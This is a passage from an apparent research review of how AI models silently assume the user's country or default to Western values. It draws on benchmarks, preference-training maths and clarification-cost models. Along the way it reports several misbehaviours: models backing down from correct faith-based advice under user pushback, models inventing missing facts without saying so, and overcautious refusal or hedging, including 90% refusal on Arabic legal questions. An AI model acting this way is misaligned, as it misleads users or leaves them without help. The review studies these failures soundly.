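| Study | What the coders or judge decided | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Suresh | Which country's rules the answer used | Two people, 150 answers | 83%, kappa 0.78 |
| Mor-Lan and colleagues | Which listed answers the reply contained | Judge and people, 80 verdicts | 92% |
| Okite and colleagues | Whether the reply suited a known fact about the user | Judge and people, 100 replies | Kappa 0.83 |
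| Arif and colleagues | Whether the reply matched a documented custom | Judge and people, 20 replies | 90%, kappa 0.80 |
| Ceron and colleagues | Whether the answer wrongly assumed the United States | Two people | Kappa 0.28, then 0.40 after discussion |

Agreement was high when the coder or judge could compare the answer with a short list of options or a known fact, and low when people had to decide for themselves whether an answer assumed too much. The protocol should therefore give a judge the local answer, the dominant answer and the seven categories, instead of a general question about bias.

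*JuICE* (2026) shows how poorly AI judges can perform without an answer key. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and language errors in 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice. One story set in Bangladesh, for example, used a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. The AI judges found at most 48% of the errors the native speakers had marked. The best judge's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of the judge's marks that were correct, was 0.51 out of 1. This task was harder than checking a drinking age because the judges had to find the exact passage and many of the errors were matters of connotation.

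A judge can also be reliable for one community but not another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities scored AI-generated stories about their own cultures. The judges' scores closely followed the community's for the Luo stories. They were 35 to 45 points higher than the community representatives' scores for the Xichangana stories, although those representatives also disagreed with each other a lot. Researchers should therefore check a judge separately for each intended context.

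Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second judge from a different company, and the models' American bias scores from the two judges correlated at 0.99. The results are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one judge, but two judges trained on similar text could share the same blind spot. Only comparing their judgments with those of people who know the local rule would reveal it.

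If people label a sample of the answers, researchers can correct the judge's overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

**corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Here sensitivity is the share of silent substitutions that the judge marks, and specificity is the share of other answers that it leaves unmarked. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 5% of answers are silent substitutions. The judge marks 80% of those and 10% of the other 95%, or 13.5% of all answers. The measured rate is nearly three times the real one because false alarms outnumber the real cases. The formula gives (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), which is 5%.

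The correction works only if people have labelled enough answers to estimate the judge's errors well. If the same judge had marked 9% of answers, the formula would give about −1%, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the formula indiscriminately because the corrected rate can be less accurate than the original. In one example from Lee and colleagues, researchers would need about 200 human-labelled answers to get a range narrower than 10 percentage points, whereas WildSEEK used 31 to check its judge on American bias.

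### Telling the evaluator who is asking

The protocol gives the evaluator, but not the model, the context the user meant. Malaviya and colleagues tested how much such context changes people's and models' judgements. They collected 1,881 questions that three models all classified as too vague to answer without more context. They then had models generate that context as follow-up questions and answers. For a request to plan a five-day trip to Switzerland, the follow-up question might be "What is your budget for the trip?" and the answer "Mid-range". Other follow-ups covered the user's location, age or expertise.

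Evaluators compared answers from three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the evaluators had the context. In the second, only the evaluators had it. In the third, both did. For each pair and setting, three people judged the answers to each of 100 questions, and five model judges evaluated the full set.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model in a pair won. The remaining questions were ties.

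| Pair and evaluators | No context | Evaluators only | Models and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash, people | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash, model judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B, people | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B, model judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large, people | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
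| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large, model judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

When both the models and the evaluators had the context, people changed their preferred model in two of the three pairs. GPT-4o, which had lost to Gemini without the context, clearly beat it. A ranking based on vague questions may therefore be weak evidence of which model serves users better when it is told who they are.

Results were mixed in the setting closest to the protocol, where only the evaluators saw the context. The model judges reversed their ranking for two pairs and broke a near tie in the third, but people kept the same order for all three. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that model judges check more mechanically than people whether an answer meets each stated condition. The human evaluation used only 100 questions per pair, so it could also have missed a small change.

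Adding context raised agreement among the model judges by about 3 to 11 percentage points and among people by about 3 to 9 points, although most of the human increases weren't statistically significant. This supports telling coders which country the user meant, but most of the invented context had nothing to do with countries, so the effect on judgements of silent substitution could be larger or smaller.

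Malaviya and colleagues also used this setting to look for defaults. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's ordinary answers would be to users from different cultures, and the ratings were higher for Western users. On 25 questions, Gemini's ratings had a correlation of only 0.53 with people's ratings. A relevance rating also can't distinguish an answer that silently uses American rules from a general one that suits Western readers slightly better.

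## Is this the same problem as defaulting to majority values?

Defaulting to majority values is only partly the same problem. When nobody asks a model for a particular moral or political outlook, it still tends to express one. This *value default* is usually close to views common in the United States and Western Europe. It probably shares some causes with silent substitution, and the same mathematics describes one of those causes. But once a user says which country they live in, there is one right emergency number, while there may still be no single right answer about whether to accept an arranged marriage.

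### Whose values models express

Researchers usually measure a value default by giving models questions from international opinion surveys and comparing the answers with people's. Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this with a question set called GlobalOpinionQA. According to *FaithfulBench*, they found that one model's default answers were closer to opinions in the United States and several European and South American countries than to those elsewhere.

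*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared five GPT models with people in 107 countries and territories, using ten questions on subjects such as national pride, trust in other people and whether abortion can be justified. The answers place each country or model on a map with two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. When no country was named, the models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. Alignment, the later training meant to make models behave as people want, may contribute to such results. Wang and Suresh cite Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) as evidence that it can narrow how much of the world models represent.

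Newer models show a similar pattern. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map test with 12 models, five of them from the Chinese Qwen and Yi families or built for Arabic. Two refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten landed in the self-expressive half of the map. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a different survey on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Most were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture.

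"Majority values" is a misleading name for this default. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested ten models in 11 languages and found that they leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, which together have about 7% of the world's people. The default doesn't fully match the American majority either. *FaithfulBench* cites a finding that models bring up religion in answers to ethical questions less often than a representative sample of American adults expected.

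Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also compared the effect of writing in a country's language with the effect of naming its culture. For each question, they measured whether the models' answers varied between countries in the same way as people's did. The 2025 preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* gives these average correlations for two surveys:

| Prompt | World Values Survey | Hofstede survey |
|---|---|---|
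| Local language, "from the perspective of a human" | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, from the perspective of someone from that country | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, from the perspective of someone from that country | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Naming the culture helped much more than using its language, and doing both was worse than naming the culture in English. For local facts, however, Veselovsky and colleagues found that models did best when the question was in the local language and named the country. The two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast is only weak evidence that the two defaults work slightly differently.

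Ignorance of other countries' values doesn't seem to be the main cause. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other recent models on the values of 40 named countries. The models were good at placing countries relative to one another but unreliable about how values had changed.

A model's survey answers may not predict the advice it gives. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) therefore gave three models ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries. Two LLM judges rated the advice from 1 (favouring the group) to 5 (favouring the individual). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would predict, and the gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers would predict, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to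 outdated stereotypes in the training text.

The exact size of the gap is doubtful, because it depends on matching each dilemma to one survey question. Arranged marriage, for example, was matched to attitudes to divorce. The 0.76 also covers more than defaults, because 540 of the 840 answers were to prompts that named the user's country. Some of the lean therefore probably remains even when the model knows where the user lives.

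### An argument that the two defaults are alike

The case for treating both defaults as one problem has four premises:

1. Something the user didn't state decides which answer is right.
2. Training pools people who differ on it.
3. The model returns one answer from the pool.
4. The user gets no sign that other people would need a different answer.

If all four are true of both defaults, a value default is just silent substitution with an outlook in place of a country.

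A country's tenancy law applies to every tenant in the country, so the unstated country determines the right answer, but no single fact about a user does this for questions about values. Surveys use the country as a stand-in, which the preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* acknowledges is a "gross simplification". A Nigerian woman who asks whether to leave an unhappy marriage may disagree with most Nigerians, and may be asking a chatbot instead of a relative for that reason. Advice that matched the Nigerian average would then substitute other people's values for hers. Some readers will also reject the idea that the right answer to certain moral questions depends on where the user lives, for example because they think forced marriage is wrong everywhere.

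Training does pool people with different laws and values, because it mixes text and ratings from many people. But a model can develop a default without this pooling. If every rater lived in the United States, training could still favour American answers, even though the ratings would include no one from other countries to outvote.

The premise that models return one answer holds only partly for law. Wang and Suresh's models mostly compared countries or stayed general when asked in English with no system prompt. Value surveys can't show whether models would do the same, because researchers usually demand a single number. When models must give one, their answers vary little between countries. The preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* measures this variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. On whether abortion can be justified, it was 0.45 for people and 0.07 for models that answered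 in the countries' languages with no culture named.

A pooled answer can also be either one country's answer or a blend of several. Emergency numbers can't be averaged, so a model that gives only one, such as 911 or 112, has to pick a country. On a ten-point scale about abortion, it can give a 6 that matches no country's view. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some questions of social tolerance, which looks more like a blend than one country's outlook replacing another's.

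These surveys can't show how often models tell users whose values an answer reflects, because a reply such as "my answer is 6" leaves no room to say so. They therefore provide no rate comparable to the one WildSEEK gives for American answers.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the most precise link between the two defaults. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the training data, such as a rater's country, religion or income.

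In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on ratings from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Most raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most customers a little reading, but the poorest don't find out how they could pay for college.

In standard preference training, raters compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns a score for each answer that fits their choices:

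**P(a preferred to b) = e^(score of a) ÷ (e^(score of a) + e^(score of b))**

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when a hidden context divides the raters, these scores rank the answers by their *Borda count*, which is also the basis of an 18th-century voting rule:

**Borda count of an answer = average share of raters who prefer it to each other answer**

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers about how much notice a landlord must give. Seventy live in country A and 30 in country B. The table also shows how useful each answer is to them, from 0 to 10. These scores are not recorded during training.

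| Answer | Use to raters in A | Use to raters in B | Borda count | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's rule, no country named | 10 | 0 | 70% | 7.0 |
| Both rules, labelled | 9 | 8 | 50% | 8.7 |
| B's rule, no country named | 0 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |

The labelled answer is the most useful on average. Thirty raters prefer it to A's rule and 70 prefer it to B's rule, so its Borda count is 50%. A's rule wins with 70%, although it's useless to everyone in B. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much, so a slight preference for brevity among 70 people outweighs what the other 30 need. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this kind of result "minority erasure".

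The two rules could instead be two pieces of advice, "take the job abroad" and "stay near your parents", and the labelled answer could be one that explains both views. If people's preferences follow the same pattern, the arithmetic doesn't change. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the question is legal or moral, which is the best reason to think the defaults are related.

The calculation doesn't always favour a silent answer, though. Suppose 40 raters come from country A, 30 from B and 30 from C, and they compare four answers. Three give one country's rule each, and the fourth gives all three rules, labelled by country. Each rater ranks their own country's rule first, the labelled answer second and the other two rules tied for last. The labelled answer beats A's rule by 60 to 40 and each of the others by 70 to 30, for a Borda count of about 67%. A's rule gets only 50%, counting ties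 as half. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda counts favour compromise answers that no group strongly objects to. So preference training is most likely to teach silent substitution when most of the raters share one context.

The proof describes an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. In practice, developers often reduce the ratings for each pair to a majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), earlier work shows that training does respect majorities if a single person judges each comparison. None of these differences would help country B in the 70–30 example, because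 A's rule wins both of its contests.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a mix of ratings, some for how helpful answers were and others for how harmless, without labeling which was which. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone, but only 53% for the mixture. The drop showed that the raters differed in some way the data didn't record. The same method might identify answers that suit one country and not another, but they didn't test this.

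### What naming the context settles

Once a user has said they are in Spain, anyone can check the emergency number on a government website. Answers to questions about values can seldom be checked this way. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) calls an answer "correct" if someone can conclusively verify it or almost everyone would agree with it, and "reasonable" if the evidence is inconclusive or large parts of the population would accept it. A legal question usually has one correct answer per country, but a moral question may have several reasonable answers even after the user has stated their country, age and religion.

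The difference also affects how developers should treat raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who provide evidence from raters who have the authority to decide. If a rater says that Spain's general emergency number is 911, the developer can look it up and overrule them. No official source settles whether adult children should obey their parents. If raters have authority on such questions because they represent the public, overruling them defeats the purpose of asking.

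A scope statement works better when a model has assumed a country or its law than when it has assumed a set of values. A reader in Seville who sees "In Mexico, 911" can quickly look up Spain's number. "From a secular, individualist point of view, take the job" is more honest than "take the job", but it doesn't tell a reader with different values what to do. Such a statement is also harder to write, because the values are often unstated assumptions in the answer.

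Questions about values also have no neutral answer to fall back on. "Only you can decide" assumes that a person's own choice should count for more than the wishes of their family or the rules of their faith. By contrast, "It depends on your country" may be useless to a tenant, but it doesn't favour any country's law. Listing every view on a question of values isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose which views are reasonable enough to include. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral, and warn that a badly chosen list can create false balance.

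They describe three ways a model could serve people who disagree. Each suits some questions better than others:

| Type of pluralism | What the model does | Legal question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all the reasonable answers | Works if each rule has a label | Someone must decide which views to include |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective the user names | Works if the model knows the rule | Can reduce a group to a stereotype |
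| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a given population would | Gives many users another country's rule | Suits simulated surveys better than personal advice |

"Overton" refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable at a given time. Distributional pluralism is the clearest example of how the two problems can need different remedies. A model that matches the spread of opinion in a country may represent its people fairly, but a model that gave callers in Madrid a random mix of emergency numbers would give some of them the wrong one. Islamic law falls between these cases because a reader can look up each of FiqhQA's four rulings but not which school is right.

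### When users state their faith

*FaithfulBench* also tests questions that fall between law and values. It contains 555 personal dilemmas for seven religious traditions and one secular philosophical tradition, with the right answer to each taken from the tradition's own texts. Someone who accepts a tradition can therefore check its answers, but those answers have no special authority for anyone else.

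Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, answered every dilemma under three conditions: with no statement of the user's faith, with a one-line statement that the user was a practising member who wanted to live by their faith, and with a guide to giving advice in that tradition. The user always argued with the first answer, and two LLM judges then scored the whole conversation from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise member would advise).

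For Sunni Islam and Roman Catholicism, the average score was −0.03 with no faith stated, 0.40 with the one-line statement and 0.71 with the guide. For Judaism, Protestantism and Eastern Christianity, it rose from 0.10 to 0.55 and then 0.84. Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy already scored 0.45 with nothing stated. So the models could give much more faithful advice than they did by default, just as many models know local customs that they don't use unless prompted.

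The researchers call the usual outlook a "secular therapeutic default", which treats obligations as options and guilt as something to relieve. One user had a weekly meeting that clashed with Friday prayer. A model called Inkling correctly explained that the prayer was an obligation, then added that "only you can decide" whether to put it off. It stated the right rule but treated it as optional, which is a different mistake from giving another religion's rule. The researchers found these patterns by reading a sample of low-scoring conversations and did not count how often they occurred. They suggest that neither the user nor the model notices the change of outlook.

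When the user states no faith, a low score isn't always the model's fault, since secular advice might suit other people who ask the same thing. But the mention of Friday prayer was a strong cue, and ignoring it is like answering in Fahrenheit after the user has mentioned a French shop.

Even when the faith was named, models still had plenty of room for improvement, partly because users could talk them out of their answers. When the faith was stated and the first answer was right, models backed down at least partly in 17% of conversations. In one, a Catholic asked whether to approve an assisted death for their dying father. GPT-5.6 Terra explained the Church's objection and suggested palliative care and a priest. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside, it replied that in secular ethics the father's own choice would carry great weight. Its score fell from +1 to −1.

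That drop is hard to interpret because the model gave the user the different context they had asked for. English law applies to a tenant in Leeds even if they ask the chatbot to ignore it. But whether a faith still binds someone who asks to set it aside is a moral question, and the scoring assumes that it does.

Naming a faith can also be too vague, just as saying "in India" is too vague for a question about inheritance law. The researchers compared the advice of seven Protestant traditions on 50 everyday questions and found real disagreement on 16%, including on oaths and the use of force. They left those questions out, so the Protestant score probably overstates how well models serve any particular Protestant.

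The scores should be treated with some caution because one of the two judges was also among the models tested, and experts reviewed samples from only three traditions. Still, the models' ranking stayed almost the same whichever judge scored them.

### Do the same models show both defaults?

If one cause explains both defaults, the models that most often assume the United States should also lean furthest towards Western values. Wang, Jiao and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list holidays and gave GPT models survey questions about values, but they tested too few models to calculate a useful correlation.

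The other evidence comes from separate studies that happen to share a model, and it doesn't suggest a close link between the two problems. GPT-5.4 relied on American rules least often among the American models in Wang and Suresh's test. It also had the lowest rate of unflagged American answers in WildSEEK without web search. Yet it gave the most individualist advice of the three models that Jeripity Venkata tested, at 0.92 points above the survey prediction. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.4 was barely ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.89, and the studies mostly compared it with different models.

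A proper test would measure both defaults in the same large group of models. It would need a rate of unflagged American answers to legal questions and a score for free-form advice, both with no context stated. The value score would be the harder one to measure reliably. Nguyen and Ahmad calculated how much a model's survey answers changed for irrelevant reasons, compared with the differences between models:

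**noise-to-signal ratio = (variation from random sampling + variation from rewording) ÷ variation between models**

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about as far as some countries are from each other. This makes it hard to rank the models by how far they lean, and a correlation depends on that ranking. It casts little doubt on the shared Western lean, since every model that could be placed was on the same side of the map.

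Noise in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

**observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)**

Reliability here is the share of the measured differences between models that is real. If the true correlation is 0.8, and the legal and value measures have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.54. With 12 models, a correlation below about 0.58 could easily be chance, so the study would probably miss a strong link. With 30 models, that threshold falls to about 0.36. More questions would also help. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) includes 101 and tests GPT-5.4 and three other models.

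Even a high correlation between the two defaults wouldn't prove that they have one cause, because a model that hedges a lot would probably score low on both, whatever it had learned about countries or values. Researchers could partly control for hedging by comparing models that commit to an answer equally often.

An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train a model to stop assuming the United States in legal questions, without showing it any moral ones, and then check whether its advice about marriage and family also changed. They could also try the reverse, training on values and testing on law. If each kind of training changed both defaults, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. If each changed only its own default, developers would have to correct the two separately, even if both came from the same American text.

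## What should a model do when the context is missing?

If a mistake would be serious and nothing in the conversation points to a place, the model should usually ask. If the place is nearly certain, or little depends on the answer, the model should answer and state at the start which place the answer applies to. There is rarely a good reason to leave this out, because a phrase like "in Mexico" takes a second to read. In tests on legal questions, though, models overlook more than half of the facts that the user left out.

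### Who asks chatbots about the law

*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* (2026), from the British legal charity JUSTICE, describes a survey of 3,287 people that the charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

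Seventy-seven of them shared their conversations. Many were about tenancy deposits, evictions, dismissal and refunds, where the rules differ between countries and sometimes within the UK. Some messages contained strong cues about the country, such as a request for a script for a phone call with a bailiff about council tax, which points clearly to Britain. A question that only asked how to get a deposit back would not identify the country.

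The survey didn't assess the quality of the replies, so it can't show how many people got another country's law. Most chatbot users had some chance of catching a mistake, since only 6% relied on AI alone and the average user consulted 3.7 sources. But they were less likely than other people with disputes to have asked a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%).

### Five ways to respond

Suppose a tenant asks, "How much notice do I have to give before I move out?" The answer is one month in country A and two months in country B, and the tenant hasn't said where they live.

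| Response | Example | Cost to the user | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Which country do you live in?" | One more message | The user gives up, or the model doesn't know the local rule |
| Answer and state the scope | "In country A, it's one month." | A few extra words | The user skips over "in country A" |
| List several contexts | "One month in A, two months in B." | More to read | The list is too long, or leaves out the user's country |
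| Infer the context | "Two months", because the user wrote in B's main language | None if the guess is right | The cue is misleading and nothing in the answer reveals the guess |
| Decline | "I can't give legal advice." | A search elsewhere | The user has nowhere else to go |

A model can combine these approaches by using a cue to choose the country and then naming that country in the answer, which adds only a few words and lets the user correct a bad guess. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location when the rules depend on it. If the model has to answer before it knows the location, they suggest briefly covering several countries. If it gives only one country's rule, they recommend saying so at the start. They also warn that too many questions would burden newcomers, who may not know the local terms, and that long comparisons are hard to read.

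Listing every possible answer works best when there are only a few. A short paragraph can cover the four Sunni rulings on a funeral prayer, but not the rules of LocQA's 20 Spanish-speaking locales. With that many, a model could give the two or three most likely answers and ask whether the user meant another locale.

Declining to answer keeps a model's error rate down but leaves the user without an answer. Gemini, for example, declined 90% of FiqhQA's Arabic questions. "It depends on your country" is more useful than a plain refusal, because the user at least learns what to add. Searching the web can't replace any of the five options, and in WildSEEK it didn't reduce American bias overall.

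When a model acts on the user's behalf, stating its assumption afterwards may be too late. If it has already emailed a landlord a month's notice, telling the tenant "I assumed you live in country A" doesn't withdraw the notice. The model should ask where the tenant lives before it sends the email, or show them a draft with the assumption at the top.

### When asking stops being worthwhile

The choice between asking and answering depends on how sure the model is and how much a mistake would cost. Here are some invented costs for the tenant, in minutes of their time:

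- Answering a clarifying question takes 2 minutes.
- Acting on the wrong country's rule costs 500 minutes, counting the extra rent as time at work.
- Reading "in country A" takes 0.1 minutes.
- If the stated country is wrong, 90% of tenants notice and spend 2 minutes asking again. The other 10% act on the wrong rule.

Let p be the probability that the model's best guess at the country is right. The expected costs are:

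**asking = 2**

**answering silently = (1 − p) × 500**

**stating the scope = 0.1 + (1 − p) × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 500) = 0.1 + (1 − p) × 51.8**

| Probability that the guess is right | Ask | Answer silently | State the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 200 | 20.8 |
| 90% | 2 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 97% | 2 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

If the model could only ask or answer silently, it should ask unless it was more than 99.6% sure of the country. Since it can also name the country in its answer, asking is worthwhile only until it is 96.3% sure. Above that, it should answer and name the country. A silent answer becomes the best option only when the model is more than 99.98% sure, and even then it saves the tenant at most six seconds.

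The result depends heavily on how many people notice that the stated country isn't theirs:

| Tenants who notice the wrong country | Asking is worthwhile if the model is less sure than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 96.3% |
| 99% | 72.8% |
| 100% | 5% |

If every user noticed when an answer said which country it applied to, the model could nearly always answer straight away, because correcting a wrong guess would take only one more message. But if half of users missed that statement, the model should ask first unless it was almost certain which country the user meant. The statement's position and wording therefore matter a great deal. "In country A, it's one month" probably works better than a note at the end of a long answer.

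Whether the model should ask also depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a mistake wasted 20 minutes instead of 500, asking would be worthwhile only when the model was less than 50% sure. A chatbot that asked where the user lived before answering every question about shop opening hours would waste more time than it saved.

Asking may also take more time than it seems. Suppose one tenant in 20 closes the chat when asked a question and spends 40 minutes finding the answer elsewhere. The average time lost by asking then rises from 2 minutes to 3.9, and the threshold falls from 96.3% to about 93%.

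All of this assumes that the model can state each country's rule correctly and that its confidence matches its accuracy. If its confidence is 97% but it is right only 80% of the time, it will state the scope, which loses the user an average of 10.5 minutes, when asking would have taken 2.

### Do models notice that something is missing?

A model has to detect that the country is missing before it can ask which one the user meant. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether models detect missing facts in questions about American law. It contains 58 complete questions and 144 incomplete versions made by removing legally important facts. Practising attorneys annotated all 202 questions, which cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. A good model should recognise that a fact is missing, say which one, and avoid a firm conclusion.

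None of the ten leading models did this reliably. The median recall, which is the share of missing facts that a model identified, was 0.44. The best F2 score was 0.46 out of 1. F2 combines recall with precision, the share of the facts flagged as missing that really were, and gives recall more weight:

**F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)**

The test sorts missing facts into eight categories, and a model can get a fairly good F2 score by always flagging all eight. If each incomplete question lacks one fact, that model's recall would be 100% and its precision 12.5%, which gives an F2 of 0.42, close to the best real score. But the model would also ask for unneeded information whenever a question was complete.

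The complete questions were included to catch models that hedge even when no context is missing. Some models did hedge on every question, while others made up the missing fact and answered without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly.

The scores cover every kind of missing fact, so they don't show how often models overlook a missing location. Questions that omit the location often omit other facts too. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting large models to specialised work, describes a similar test with a question about a goat that injured two farmhands. The question doesn't say which state's law applies or who owns the goat. If a model asks about the owner but assumes a particular state, it has addressed only one of the two gaps. Because *InsufficiencyBench* covers only American law, a model could also score perfectly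 on it while assuming that every user lives in the United States.

Other tests suggest models seldom ask for facts even when they have the chance. *DLawBench* (2026) simulates legal consultations over several messages. One model, GLM-5.1, mentioned 77% of the relevant facts in its final memos but scored only 0.36 out of 1 for asking follow-up questions specific to the case. In *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), models had to decide whether people qualified for benefits under a law with five requirements. When the researchers withheld the facts on one requirement, standard models still gave a decision. The paper's own system, SPEC, identified the gap and answered "inconclusive".

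Simply telling a model to ask more questions may not help. *Learning When Not to Decide* cites MediQ, a medical benchmark on which models did 11% worse with that instruction than when they diagnosed immediately. It also cites QuestBench, where models chose the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time, even for logic and maths problems they could solve when nothing was missing. When the missing fact is the user's country, choosing the question should be easier because it is nearly always the same, but noticing that the answer depends on the country is hard.

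Better reasoning doesn't necessarily fix this either. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 that extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining to answer when they should, by 24% on average. Newer models may have improved, but the ten tested in *InsufficiencyBench* still had this problem in 2026.

Some developers of legal tools don't rely on the model to notice missing context. Yao et al. (2025) built a legal assistant that first has the user select a location, then asks multiple-choice questions about other missing facts. In *I Don't Know What to Say*, Huang, Wu and colleagues generate a short questionnaire for people who don't know which facts matter. A compulsory location menu makes sense in a legal app, where nearly every answer depends on the place, but it would be a nuisance in a general chatbot because most questions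 there have nothing to do with location.

### How people react to clarifying questions

Clarifying questions can make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with a chatbot's help, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three answers, one sound and two with a planted mistake that broke one of the task's stated requirements.

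| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the sound answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they also accepted more flawed answers. This was partly reasonable, because the answers they received matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group got a random choice. They named the mistake in 30% of flawed answers, compared with 38% for the other group, but that difference could be chance.

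The most important result for missing context is that people's acceptance of a flawed answer varied with whether the chatbot had asked about the part containing the mistake. In one task, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. The chatbot asked whether the user wanted to install it themselves, followed their choice, and recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted the whole answer 60% of the time when the mistake was in a part that a question had covered, and 43% of the time when it was in a part that no question had covered.

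Similarly, if a tenant tells a chatbot they live in Wales and the reply begins "In Wales" but gives the English rule, the tenant may be less likely to check it than if the chatbot had never asked where they lived. The experiment was about preferences, though, and people may read a legal answer more carefully than advice about earbuds. Asking is still useful, since it prevents the error when the model knows the Welsh rule. Developers should test what happens after the user replies, as well as whether the model asks.

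No published trial seems to have tested scope statements with real users. In the closest study that Zheng and colleagues cite, people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". A scope statement such as "In country A, it's one month" sounds confident by comparison, and it helps only if readers compare that country with their own. A trial could give tenants in two countries the same answer, with the country named at the start, at the end or nowhere, and count how many act on the wrong rule. The cost calculation depends most on that number.

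### Guessing from language, location or profile

Immigrants and international students often ask questions in a language that doesn't match the country whose law applies to them. A model that infers the country from the language would do well on average but worst for the people who need the most help.

A device's location is usually better evidence, but the user may be asking about somewhere else. A student in Toronto may have a question about the lease on their mother's flat in Lagos, and someone on holiday in Spain may have one about their job in Leeds. For an emergency number, though, the current location is the right one to use.

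Past conversations can help too, as Okite and colleagues found when they gave models an old chat that revealed the user's country. But people move, and they ask on behalf of relatives and clients, so the model should still say which country its answer applies to. If an old chat mentions a flat in Berlin, for example, the model can answer for Germany but should begin with "In Germany".

Guessing from a name or dialect is harder to defend. Suppose a woman in Mumbai asks about her inheritance, and the model assumes from her surname that she is Muslim. She gets the wrong law if the guess is wrong, and even if it's right, the model has inferred her religion, which she never mentioned and may not want a company to store. A correct guess can also lead to stereotyped writing, as happened in some tests when the prompt named a culture. The model could avoid guessing by listing the Hindu, Muslim and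 Christian rules, or by asking which law applies to her family.

### What developers tell their models to do

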